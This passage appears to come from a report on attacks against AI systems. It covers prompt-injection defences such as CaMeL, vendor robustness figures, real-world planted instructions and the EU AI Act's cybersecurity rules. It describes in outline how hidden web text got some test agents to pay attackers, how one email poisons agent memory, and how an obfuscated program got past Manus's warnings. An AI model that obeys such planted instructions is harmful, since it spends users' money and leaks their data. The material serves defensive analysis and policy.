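Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any such policies on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. They ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. The effect varied widely by model. CaMeL reduced the rate from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent for GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark,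 because large-scale adaptive testing has found successful attacks against every leading model it covered. Since this benchmark can't show a benefit for a model like GPT-5.5, the case for using CaMeL with such a model rests on the design's guarantee.

The attacks that still succeeded all exploited the handover from one agent to another. When an agent includes text from a web page in its request to a second agent, the second agent's planning model treats the whole request as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, much as a parameterised query does, and no attack succeeded after that.

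CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. On another benchmark of multi-step professional work, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channel for data reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. The planning model has to write its program without seeing the data first, so it cannot easily adjust the plan if the data differ from what the program assumes. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences based on prompts or filters.

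*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that it blocked every attack with policy checks on, but the agent's usefulness fell sharply. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. Peters-Gill and colleagues, also testing without policies, measured a success rate of only 0.2 per cent. The results may differ because the two tests used different attacks. CaMeL may not be both safe and useful without carefully chosen policies.

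Some requests defeat this kind of separation. If a user tells an agent to pay the bill in an email, the email has to supply the amount and the account number, so a false bill can redirect the payment. CaMeL's developers exclude this case from their threat model. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent systems failed on largely the same few cases, and suggests that these cases mark the limit of what tracking the origin of data can achieve.

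Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers whose designs impose similar restrictions, deliberately preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A lender could accept that for an assistant that only summarises letters, but it would be harder to accept for a general office assistant, whose main attraction is that it can do almost anything.

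### Test results from 2026

Recent models resist planted instructions much better than the models of 2025, although most of the evidence comes from their developers. The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on that model's abilities and risks, includes a test by the security company Gray Swan. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time with a single attempt and 2.0 per cent of the time with 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

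OpenAI's own tests show that planted instructions (indirect attacks) succeed far more often than attacks typed into the chat (direct attacks). GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the newer GPT-6 Sol as 99.99 per cent robust to direct attacks and 97.13 per cent robust to indirect ones, which implies failure rates of 0.01 and 2.87 per cent. If OpenAI used the same test both times, the failure rate on indirect attacks fell by about a quarter in two months.

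The results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing and which safeguards surround the model. Anthropic has published figures with and without safeguards:

| Model and task | Attacks that succeed on the model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, using a browser | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, writing code | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 5, using a browser | 3.70% | 0% in 129 scenarios |

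The rows come from different tests, so they do not show a trend. Safeguards also vary in quality. According to Anthropic, an older set of safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0 to 7.6 per cent. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.8 did much worse in a browser than when writing code, with attackers hijacking it about 31 per cent of the time before safeguards were applied. A single figure for a model is therefore a poor guide to how secure a product is. A lender choosing an agent needs results for its intended task, with the safeguards it will use.

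Security companies that test these models from outside sell protection, so they have an interest in finding weaknesses. In *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Cisco tested 15 models from five companies for jailbreaks and found that persistence made a large difference.

### Why the number of tries matters

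An adversary rarely has to stop after one failure. They can send a hundred emails, or plant one text on a page that a hundred agents will read. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent and n at 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Even at Opus 5's rate of 0.2 per cent, the chance is about 18 per cent over 100 independent tries and about 86 per cent over 1,000.

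Repeated attempts are not fully independent in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with a hundred. The model probably resists some attacks almost every time, so repeating them gains little. The formula, which assumes independence, can exaggerate the danger from a persistent attacker, but the single-attempt figure understates it much more. Developers should publish results for several numbers of attempts, as Anthropic did here.

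Cisco tested models with single prompts and with conversations that continued after a refusal. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate of attacks rose from 2.7 per cent for single prompts to 24.7 per cent for conversations with GPT-5.4, from 3.6 to 16.2 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6, and from 18.1 to 73.3 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro. The rate fell for three Amazon models. Nova Micro, for example, failed against 64.9 per cent of single prompts but only 30.9 per cent of longer attacks, so neither rate reliably predicts the other. Switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate in conversations from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent, and Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes that the mode is off by default.

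Defenders can make repeated attempts harder. David C recommends logging what a model reads and does, including failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need to refine their attack and the early failures can reveal them. This works better against an attacker who emails one company repeatedly than against one who tries a hundred companies once each.

### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

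David C argues that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection as they can SQL injection. They use training, detection and labels to impose a distinction between instructions and data, but the underlying technology has no such distinction. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to make attacks harder and limit their damage. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

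The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation, gave similar advice in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it recommended developers restrict what the model can do and assume that attackers will eventually get past its defences.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is more optimistic, because no attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's safeguards were on. These safeguards scan incoming text for planted instructions and separately block dangerous actions, so an attacker has to beat both. But 129 scenarios are too few to show that the problem is solved. If the true success rate were 2.3 per cent, a test of 129 scenarios would still find no successful attacks about one time in twenty. Attackers may also find new methods once they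 have studied the safeguards, as they did with the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

CaMeL offers a better answer, and David C himself cites the work behind it. It enforces the separation between instructions and data in the ordinary software around the model. The model is as easy to confuse as before, so his argument that the model itself has no such boundary still stands. The practical question is how much a confused model can do. He repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer: while a model processes information from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, an agent reading a loan applicant's letter could add a document to her file, because she could do that herself, but it could not open another borrower's records or approve her loan.

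## How often such attacks happen and when a robust model is worth its cost

Most publicly documented attacks on AI systems are by researchers looking for weaknesses. People who argue for requiring robustness assume that malicious attackers are doing the same, or soon will. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2019, called the danger "serious, widespread, and already here". It recommended that regulators require security measures wherever an attack on AI would have severe consequences for society. Its opening example is a terrorist who uses tape to make self-driving cars mistake stop signs for green lights, though only researchers are publicly known to have tried anything like this.

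There are three kinds of evidence about attacks on AI systems. The first is laboratory demonstrations, in which researchers attack a model in a test they control. The second is flaws in deployed products, where an attack works on something people use, although the finder may report the flaw before any criminal exploits it. The third is attacks with victims, in which somebody exploits a weakness for their own ends and harms someone else. All three are evidence of what attackers can do, but only attacks with victims are evidence of how much harm results.

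### Attacks with victims

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations as they happened, without a person approving the changes. Users could therefore poison it without an algorithm, by sending it racist messages. Tay soon posted racist messages of its own, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that having a person review the changes would have cost little compared with the scandal or with building a robust version of Tay.

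Raff and colleagues also examined eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, most of them from a public list kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. They left out attacks made entirely by hand, such as the one on Tay. Three of the eight were academic experiments, including a printed patch on a hat that confuses face recognition. In three others, outsiders disclosed a weakness that no criminal is known to have used. In one of the remaining two, Google accused Microsoft's Bing in 2011 of copying its search results, which Microsoft denied. In the other, fraudsters in China obtained $77 million from a government tax office that used face recognition to validate invoices. They stole people's photographs and impersonated them with deepfakes (realistic fake video). Raff and colleagues think the office could have largely prevented this by registering people in person and giving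 each a cryptographic key.

They also doubted that many people would steal a model, since a thief could build one instead and a stolen copy would always lag behind the original. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 are evidence against this. If its figures are right, people already routinely copy models through their interfaces, which harms the models' developers.

### Malicious web pages and criminals' tools

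Most of the 2026 evidence on prompt injection concerns attempts, with no confirmed victims. In April, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion web pages. Google searched for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to assess whether the text was out of place, and then had people check the results. Many of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. Most of the real injections were pranks, guidance on summarising the page, or attempts to promote a business or keep agents away.

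A small number of the instructions were written to steal data, and several were written to delete files on the user's computer. Google found these attempts crude. The number of malicious instructions rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google could not see whether any agent had followed the instructions, and the archive leaves out most social media.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reported findings from Google and from Forcepoint, a security company that searched for live attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Forcepoint's findings included a page with full instructions for paying someone $5,000 through PayPal. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

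Another security company, Zscaler, came closer to finding a victim. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the company found a website whose hidden text told agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. Zscaler built a test agent that could make payments and ran it with 26 language models, four of which paid. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but not in the amount of the fee, so there is no proof that any agent outside the test paid.

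Some ordinary businesses are trying similar methods. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that Microsoft checked AI-related links in emails for 60 days and found more than 50 examples from 31 companies of what it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". The companies were trying to plant instructions in an assistant's long-term memory. A user who gets biased recommendations as a result would probably never know.

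Criminals are also building tools for prompt injection. Proofpoint, which sells email security, reports in *Notes from Underground* that sellers on closed forums offer programs that produce emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, at prices starting at about $150 a month. Underhill (2026) covered this research in August in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and says that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation. The only live case it mentions is a scam page, found by Palo Alto Networks, with hidden text meant to get it past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

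Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August and found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and a common standard for connecting agents to tools rose by 67 per cent. This figure measures discussion, not attacks, and many people on these forums want to use agents for hacking rather than attack them.

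Others disguise ordinary malware as add-ons for agents. Help Net Security describes a campaign with roughly 7,600 fraudulent software repositories, more than 800 of which posed as AI add-ons. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the security company ESET has seen a big rise in malicious toolsets. Someone who installs one may well become a victim, but a more robust model would not help them.

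### Flaws in products and laboratory results

In 2019, researchers found a way past a deployed malware detector made by Cylance, an antivirus company. The detector combined a machine-learning model with a list of trusted software to prevent false alarms. The researchers worked out the list from the product, and when they added text from it to malicious files, the detector classified them as harmless. Raff and colleagues cite no confirmed criminal use of this flaw. They note that the researchers had rediscovered a trick described in 2005 for getting unwanted messages past spam filters by adding "good words" to them.

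Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reported that four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July. Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026) summarises all four results, which are of different kinds.

| Attack | Original research | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Another browser extension fakes a user's click, and Claude for Chrome reads the user's email | Manifold Security | Flaw in a deployed product |
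| One email plants a false memory in a personal agent | Apparently the MemGhost paper | Laboratory demonstration |
| Fewer than ten malicious examples make a model write insecure code | Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues | Laboratory demonstration |
| Connectors to outside services gain new functions without the user's control | PromptArmor | Weakness in deployed products |

Manifold's attack worked because Claude for Chrome did not check whether the click came from a person. The Hacker News (2026) examined the current version and confirmed the flaw, which Anthropic had not fixed by 14 July. In the default mode, the user still has to approve the task. The flaw is an ordinary software error, and even a model that ignored every planted instruction would have carried out the forged request.

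CybersecAsia's *Just a single malicious email can poison your AI agent's memory* describes the memory attack as a proof of concept. Callahan's *MemGhost Attack Turns Agent Memory Into a Permanent Backdoor* gives the attack's success rate as 87.5 per cent.

Manus, a deployed agent that can read its user's Gmail, also had a security flaw. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs first sent Manus an email with hidden instructions, which it flagged to the user as malicious. The researchers then encoded a harmless program in an obscure way. Manus ran the program while decoding the email and warned the user only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw privately, and the attack no longer works.

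### The sceptical case

In 2018, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defences mostly studied abstract games with no connection to a specific security problem. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and doesn't need a pattern that people cannot see. Limiting the size of each change to ε makes experiments comparable, but few real attackers have to keep to such a limit. One of the researchers, Goodfellow, had helped introduce the fast gradient sign method.

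*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2023 paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, argues that actual attackers use simple tactics and that researchers should take the cost of an attack into account. Proofpoint similarly says that real prompt injections are scarce because criminals still do well by deceiving people, so they have little reason to change their methods.

Raff and colleagues apply this reasoning to the organisation that has to pay for a defence. A white-box attack on a medical scan requires so much access that the attacker could more easily alter the patient's record. Attackers with less knowledge succeed less often. In one realistic test, they succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, while a white-box attack always succeeded. Raff and colleagues consider altered inputs a realistic threat and recommend differential privacy against leaks of training data. They rate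 poisoning as unrealistic for most companies, partly because an attacker may have to corrupt a lot of data. The finding that 250 documents can be enough weakens that argument, but they are right that known poisoning attacks are rare.

They therefore recommend measures outside the model. A company can make users register with a credit card, add simple rules that are hard to get around, or retrain the model every quarter so that an attack prepared against the old version may fail. It can also digitally sign each training record and its label so that later tampering can be detected.

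They make an exception for Cylance, which needed a more robust model because anyone could buy the product and study it at leisure. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, which face more determined attackers. A lender should therefore at least assess the risk to each of its models before deciding it doesn't need a robust one.

### Three replies

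One reply is that agents have made successful attacks more harmful. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that in August 2026 researchers from the security company Zenity used a malicious calendar invitation to take over a computer through Perplexity's Comet browser in about five seconds. Perplexity fixed that flaw, but of the five companies whose products Zenity tested, only Google fixed every flaw the researchers reported. In a survey cited by TechRadar, 36 per cent of consumers had given an agent access to their email and 20 per cent to financial accounts.

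The stakes are higher, but this does not necessarily favour a robust model. Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked three companies' coding agents and obtained secrets from Anthropic's. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he said that the real flaws were in the software around the model, which approved a command because it looked safe and then published the output by default. Prompt injection, he said, was only the means of delivering the attack. His experience supports Raff and colleagues' advice to work outside the model.

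Another reply, which is plausible, is that incidents go unreported. Ransomware victims receive a demand for money, but an employee whose assistant had leaked files through EchoLeak would have seen nothing unusual. Companies also rarely gain from publicising an attack, and Raff and colleagues cite research showing that most practitioners know little about attacks on machine learning. But unreported incidents are hard to measure, so they cannot by themselves justify any particular amount of spending.

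A company can estimate its own risk by investigating a random sample of decisions, as Raff and colleagues advise. Suppose a lender thoroughly checks 300 applications and finds no attack. If 1 per cent of applications were attacks, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be only about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The lender can therefore be fairly confident that the true share is below 1 per cent, provided its investigators would recognise an attack.

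The last reply is that attackers adapt. Meged reported several flaws to Anthropic, and he says he learned from each fix where to look next. Raff and colleagues agree that if companies improve only their conventional security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They advise making robustness part of a long-term plan, though adaptive attacks threaten robust models too.

### Comparing the costs

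Raff and colleagues provide a formula for deciding between an ordinary and a robust model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on others. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the two models break even when

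z = A · p

With A at 95 per cent and p at 1 per cent, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth using. If an error caused by an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the same reasoning gives

z = A · p · k / (1 − p + p · k)

For k = 10, the robust model can lose up to 8.7 points. A lender could easily have a k of 10, since an honest borrower approved by mistake may repay part of the loan, while a fraudster moves the money abroad.

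Real robust models do much worse under attack than the formula assumes. The best one on RobustBench is 1.10 points less accurate than an ordinary model on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 73.71 points more accurate on attacked ones. If errors on both kinds of image do equal harm, the gain offsets the loss when 73.71 × p = 1.10 × (1 − p), where p is the share of images that are attacks. That share is about 1.5 per cent, and few companies know whether attacks make up that much of their input.

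The formula also leaves out other ways to protect the system. Suppose forged applications cost the lender 50,000 a year. Even if a robust model stopped all of them, its extra errors would cost 100,000. A manual check of suspicious applications would cost 20,000 and stop 80 per cent of the attacks.

| Lender's choice | Cost of the measure | Remaining attack losses | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
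| Do nothing | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Robust model | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Manual check | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

The manual check is the cheapest choice, and the robust model costs more than the attacks do. Several changes would reverse this:

| What changes | Do nothing | Manual check | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks would cost 500,000 | 500,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| The robust model's extra errors cost only 20,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
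| Attackers learn to get past the check, which now stops 20 per cent, and attacks would cost 150,000 | 150,000 | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| Decisions are too fast for a manual check, and attacks would cost 150,000 | 150,000 | not possible | 100,000 |

If nothing else changes, the robust model becomes the better choice once attacks would cost more than 400,000 a year, or once its extra errors cost less than 30,000. A rare disaster can add as much to the average cost of attacks as many small frauds. A 1 per cent chance each year of losing 50 million is an average loss of 500,000 a year, but a lender that had never suffered such a loss might leave it out of the calculation.

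The result depends on how well the robust model works. If it stops only 90 per cent of attacks, it is better than the manual check only when attacks would cost more than 800,000. If it stops 80 per cent, the same as the manual check, it is never the better choice.

These totals include only the lender's losses. If an attack exposes borrowers' records, the borrowers bear much of the harm, and if a robust model wrongly refuses more honest applicants, those applicants miss out on loans they could have repaid. The cheapest choice for the lender may therefore be wrong for borrowers and applicants, which is a better argument for legal requirements than the claim that attacks are already widespread.

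## From demonstrated attacks to legal and technical requirements

Resistance to attack is becoming a legal requirement in the European Union. Apart from outright bans, the strictest rules in the EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, apply to what it calls high-risk systems. These include AI used in medical devices, recruitment, law enforcement and creditworthiness assessments, such as the lender's credit model. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A lender that builds its own credit model is therefore the provider, while one that buys the model is a deployer and has fewer duties.

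In its 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act, the European Commission accepted that any business has to ensure that its product works, but it wanted the requirements in law so that "substandard operators" would have to improve (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). That reasoning applies to careless firms, but not to a careful lender that spends too little on robustness because its borrowers would bear most of the loss.

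### How resistance to attack moved from robustness to cybersecurity

The Act grew out of the 2019 ethics guidelines, which made resilience to attack part of "technical robustness and safety". The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI still placed it under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, treated accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as three separate properties and moved resilience to attack into cybersecurity.

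The final Act keeps this division. Its "robustness" is roughly what researchers call non-adversarial robustness, while its "cybersecurity" includes adversarial robustness, so adversarial examples are covered in the paragraph on cybersecurity. Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory and non-binding introduction, still uses "technical robustness" in the older sense, which includes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance. Nolte and colleagues think this usage is left over from the guidelines.

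### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring these properties. RobustBench is an existing benchmark of this kind, but it covers only images. Paragraph 3 requires the provider's instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested.

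Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise from contact with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include a backup system. For the credit model, this paragraph covers mistyped incomes and probably a recession.

Under the same paragraph, if a system continues to learn in use, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that its outputs bias the data it learns from. If the credit model refuses everyone from one neighbourhood, for example, the lender never finds out who there would have repaid, and the model may go on refusing them. A model that no longer learns can also perform worse when its decisions change the world around it, and Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider may have to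 address this under paragraph 1.

Paragraph 5 requires a high-risk system to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It is disputable whether an applicant who alters her own form counts as an unauthorised third party. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks and, where appropriate, include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" certain attacks. The Act's duties towards the people a system decides about are mostly in other articles.

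Researchers had demonstrated every attack on the list before the Act became law, and later work has shown that some of them are hard to stop.

| Term in paragraph 5 | Research on the attack | What defences achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (of training data) | Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents in models of up to 13 billion parameters | Hashes expose swapped files, but filters can miss well-written false text |
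| Model poisoning (of pre-trained components) | Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in pre-training that survived later training on clean data | Provenance records help to trace a bad component, but benchmark scores do not reveal it |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits, and Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames | The best model on RobustBench classifies 73.71 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack |
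| Confidentiality attacks | Carlini and colleagues worked out which records were in a training set | Differential privacy limits leaks about single records, at some cost in accuracy |
| Model flaws | No established research under this name | Unclear |

Jailbreaks and prompt injection are not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive. The opening sentence of paragraph 5 is broad enough to cover instructions that an outsider plants in a document. Nolte and colleagues also place jailbreaks under cybersecurity, which is less certain because a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot usually has permission to use it, though not in that way.

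### Problems with the wording

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity broadly enough to cover anything that could damage a system, whether or not anyone intended it, including a flood in a data centre. The AI Act limits cybersecurity to deliberate acts and treats accidents as a matter of robustness, a split that Nolte and colleagues call artificial. The difference matters because Article 42 of the AI Act presumes that a system certified under the Cybersecurity Act meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only to the extent that the certificate covers those requirements. A lender that buys a certified credit model still has to check whether anyone tested it for poisoning and adversarial examples, because the certificate may cover only threats such as floods and stolen passwords.

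Another difficulty is that paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults, while paragraph 5 requires them to be "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the duty is slightly stricter for faults, perhaps because providers can control faults better than attackers. This explanation fits a software error better than a recession, which no provider controls. The wording also permits the opposite reading, because "as resilient as possible" allows some faults to get through, while "resilient", taken literally, makes no such allowance for attacks.

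The Act also regulates whole systems, while most research on robustness tests models. A system includes sensors, databases, user interfaces and whatever processes the model's inputs and outputs. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring the provider to assess each component separately and then combine the results. This is hard when an adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose the lender has three checks, each of which misses 10 per cent of forged applications. If the checks fail independently, one forgery in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same forgeries, one in ten gets through, and a forger who knows the checks will aim for those. The provider therefore has to test the assembled system against attacks, as well as its parts.

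"Model flaws" has no agreed meaning. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a programmer's mistake, but the attacks listed before it in the Act also work on models whose programmers made no mistake. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading the term as any flaw that lets someone exploit an "AI-specific" vulnerability. The Act does not define "AI-specific" either, so they propose calling a vulnerability AI-specific if replacing the model with hand-written rules would remove it.

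The test gives sensible results for the lender. The clerk's invented employer exploits an AI-specific vulnerability, because a written rule based on debts and income would not use the employer's name. A forged payslip would also lead to a wrong decision under the written rule, so the vulnerability it exploits is not specific to AI. The provider may still have to guard against forged payslips under the opening sentence of paragraph 5, which covers system vulnerabilities in general.

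Paragraph 5 also mentions only technical solutions, although the cheapest protection may be organisational, such as having a loan officer check suspicious applications. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must take organisational measures against attacks. Deployers must take both technical and organisational measures to ensure they follow the provider's instructions, which partly fills the gap.

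The Act does not define "consistent" performance. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a measure such as robust accuracy should vary little over time. This could be misleading for attacks, because people can find new weaknesses in a model that hasn't changed. For instance, the measured robust accuracy of one leading CIFAR-10 model fell by about two points when someone found a stronger attack. A provider that repeated only the old test every year would have reported no change.

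### Whether any model could comply

On a strict reading, paragraph 5 would rule out every known model, and no provider could comply by buying or training a better one. The best image classifier on RobustBench gets more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images wrong under attack, and none of the twelve language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues tested proved robust.

Other parts of the Act count against the strict reading. Paragraph 1 requires only an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and under Article 8 providers must take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art. Article 9, on risk management, allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues consider this realistic, since nobody can anticipate every kind of attack and adversaries keep adapting to defences.

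This answers the objection, but much now depends on what counts as acceptable. A provider cannot justify a weak model just by showing that nobody has built a better one. If a classifier controlled the door to a laboratory and failed on a quarter of attacked images, the provider would have to add a guard or use a different technology. The same classifier might be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, where an attacker has little to gain. The provider makes this judgement first and a regulator may review it later, but Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for either to use.

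The provider also chooses how to measure accuracy, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under some metrics than others. Suppose 100 of 10,000 loan applications are forged and the credit model normally catches 90 of them. If an adaptive attack gets all 100 through, overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points, while the share of forgeries caught falls from 90 per cent to zero. A provider that reported only overall accuracy would appear to have a robust model.

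### General-purpose models

The lender's chatbot probably runs on a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks. The Act has separate rules for these models. Article 55 covers those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their providers must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and carry out and document adversarial testing. Recital 115 lists dangers that the protection should address, including model theft, accidental leaks and the circumvention of safety measures, such as by jailbreaks.

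Article 55 contains no robustness requirement like that in Article 15. A developer has to protect its model from theft, but Nolte and colleagues found no explicit duty to keep the model working when its inputs are noisy or conditions change. They suggest this gap may result from the political negotiations, since the first draft of the Act did not cover general-purpose models. Models without systemic risk are exempt from both duties. But if a company builds one into a high-risk system, Article 15 applies to that system, and the company may have to answer for the security of a model it did not train and cannot inspect.

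"Adequate" in Article 55 probably doesn't set a lower standard than "appropriate" in Article 15, because the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions each use one word for both. A developer can't tell from either word which thieves it must be able to stop. RAND's five security levels would be more useful, because each is defined by the attackers that a developer should withstand.

### The draft standard

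Article 15 leaves the technical details to standards, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators presume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then demonstrate compliance another way.

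The draft standard for paragraph 5 is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), usually called prEN 18282. It requires the provider to determine the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks. For each item on Article 15's list, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem, as the article requires. A chapter on testing covers what testers should assume the attacker knows, when to retest, and what counts as a pass. The draft also has a section on generative models and defines direct and indirect prompt injection.

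Some of the draft's definitions could affect what providers test. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which arguably excludes stickers on a stop sign, although its broader term "model evasion" would include them. Its definition of cybersecurity follows Recital 76 in referring to "malicious" third parties, whereas Article 15 uses "unauthorised". The wording affects who counts as an attacker, because a researcher who probes a system without permission is unauthorised but not malicious.

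According to the draft, no set of measures can stop every attack. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible, given how many defences have failed, but without careful review of the justifications, a provider could use it to avoid an expensive defence that works.

CEN and CENELEC submitted prEN 18282 for public enquiry in May 2026, and the enquiry in Germany ran until 15 July, according to the national standards body, DIN (2026). iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. Only one standard has completed the whole process so far. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard that gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, so it does not help a provider show that a system resists attack.

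The standards are well behind schedule. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures they adopted in October 2025. A small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A standard could skip the formal vote after a positive public enquiry, and comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version.

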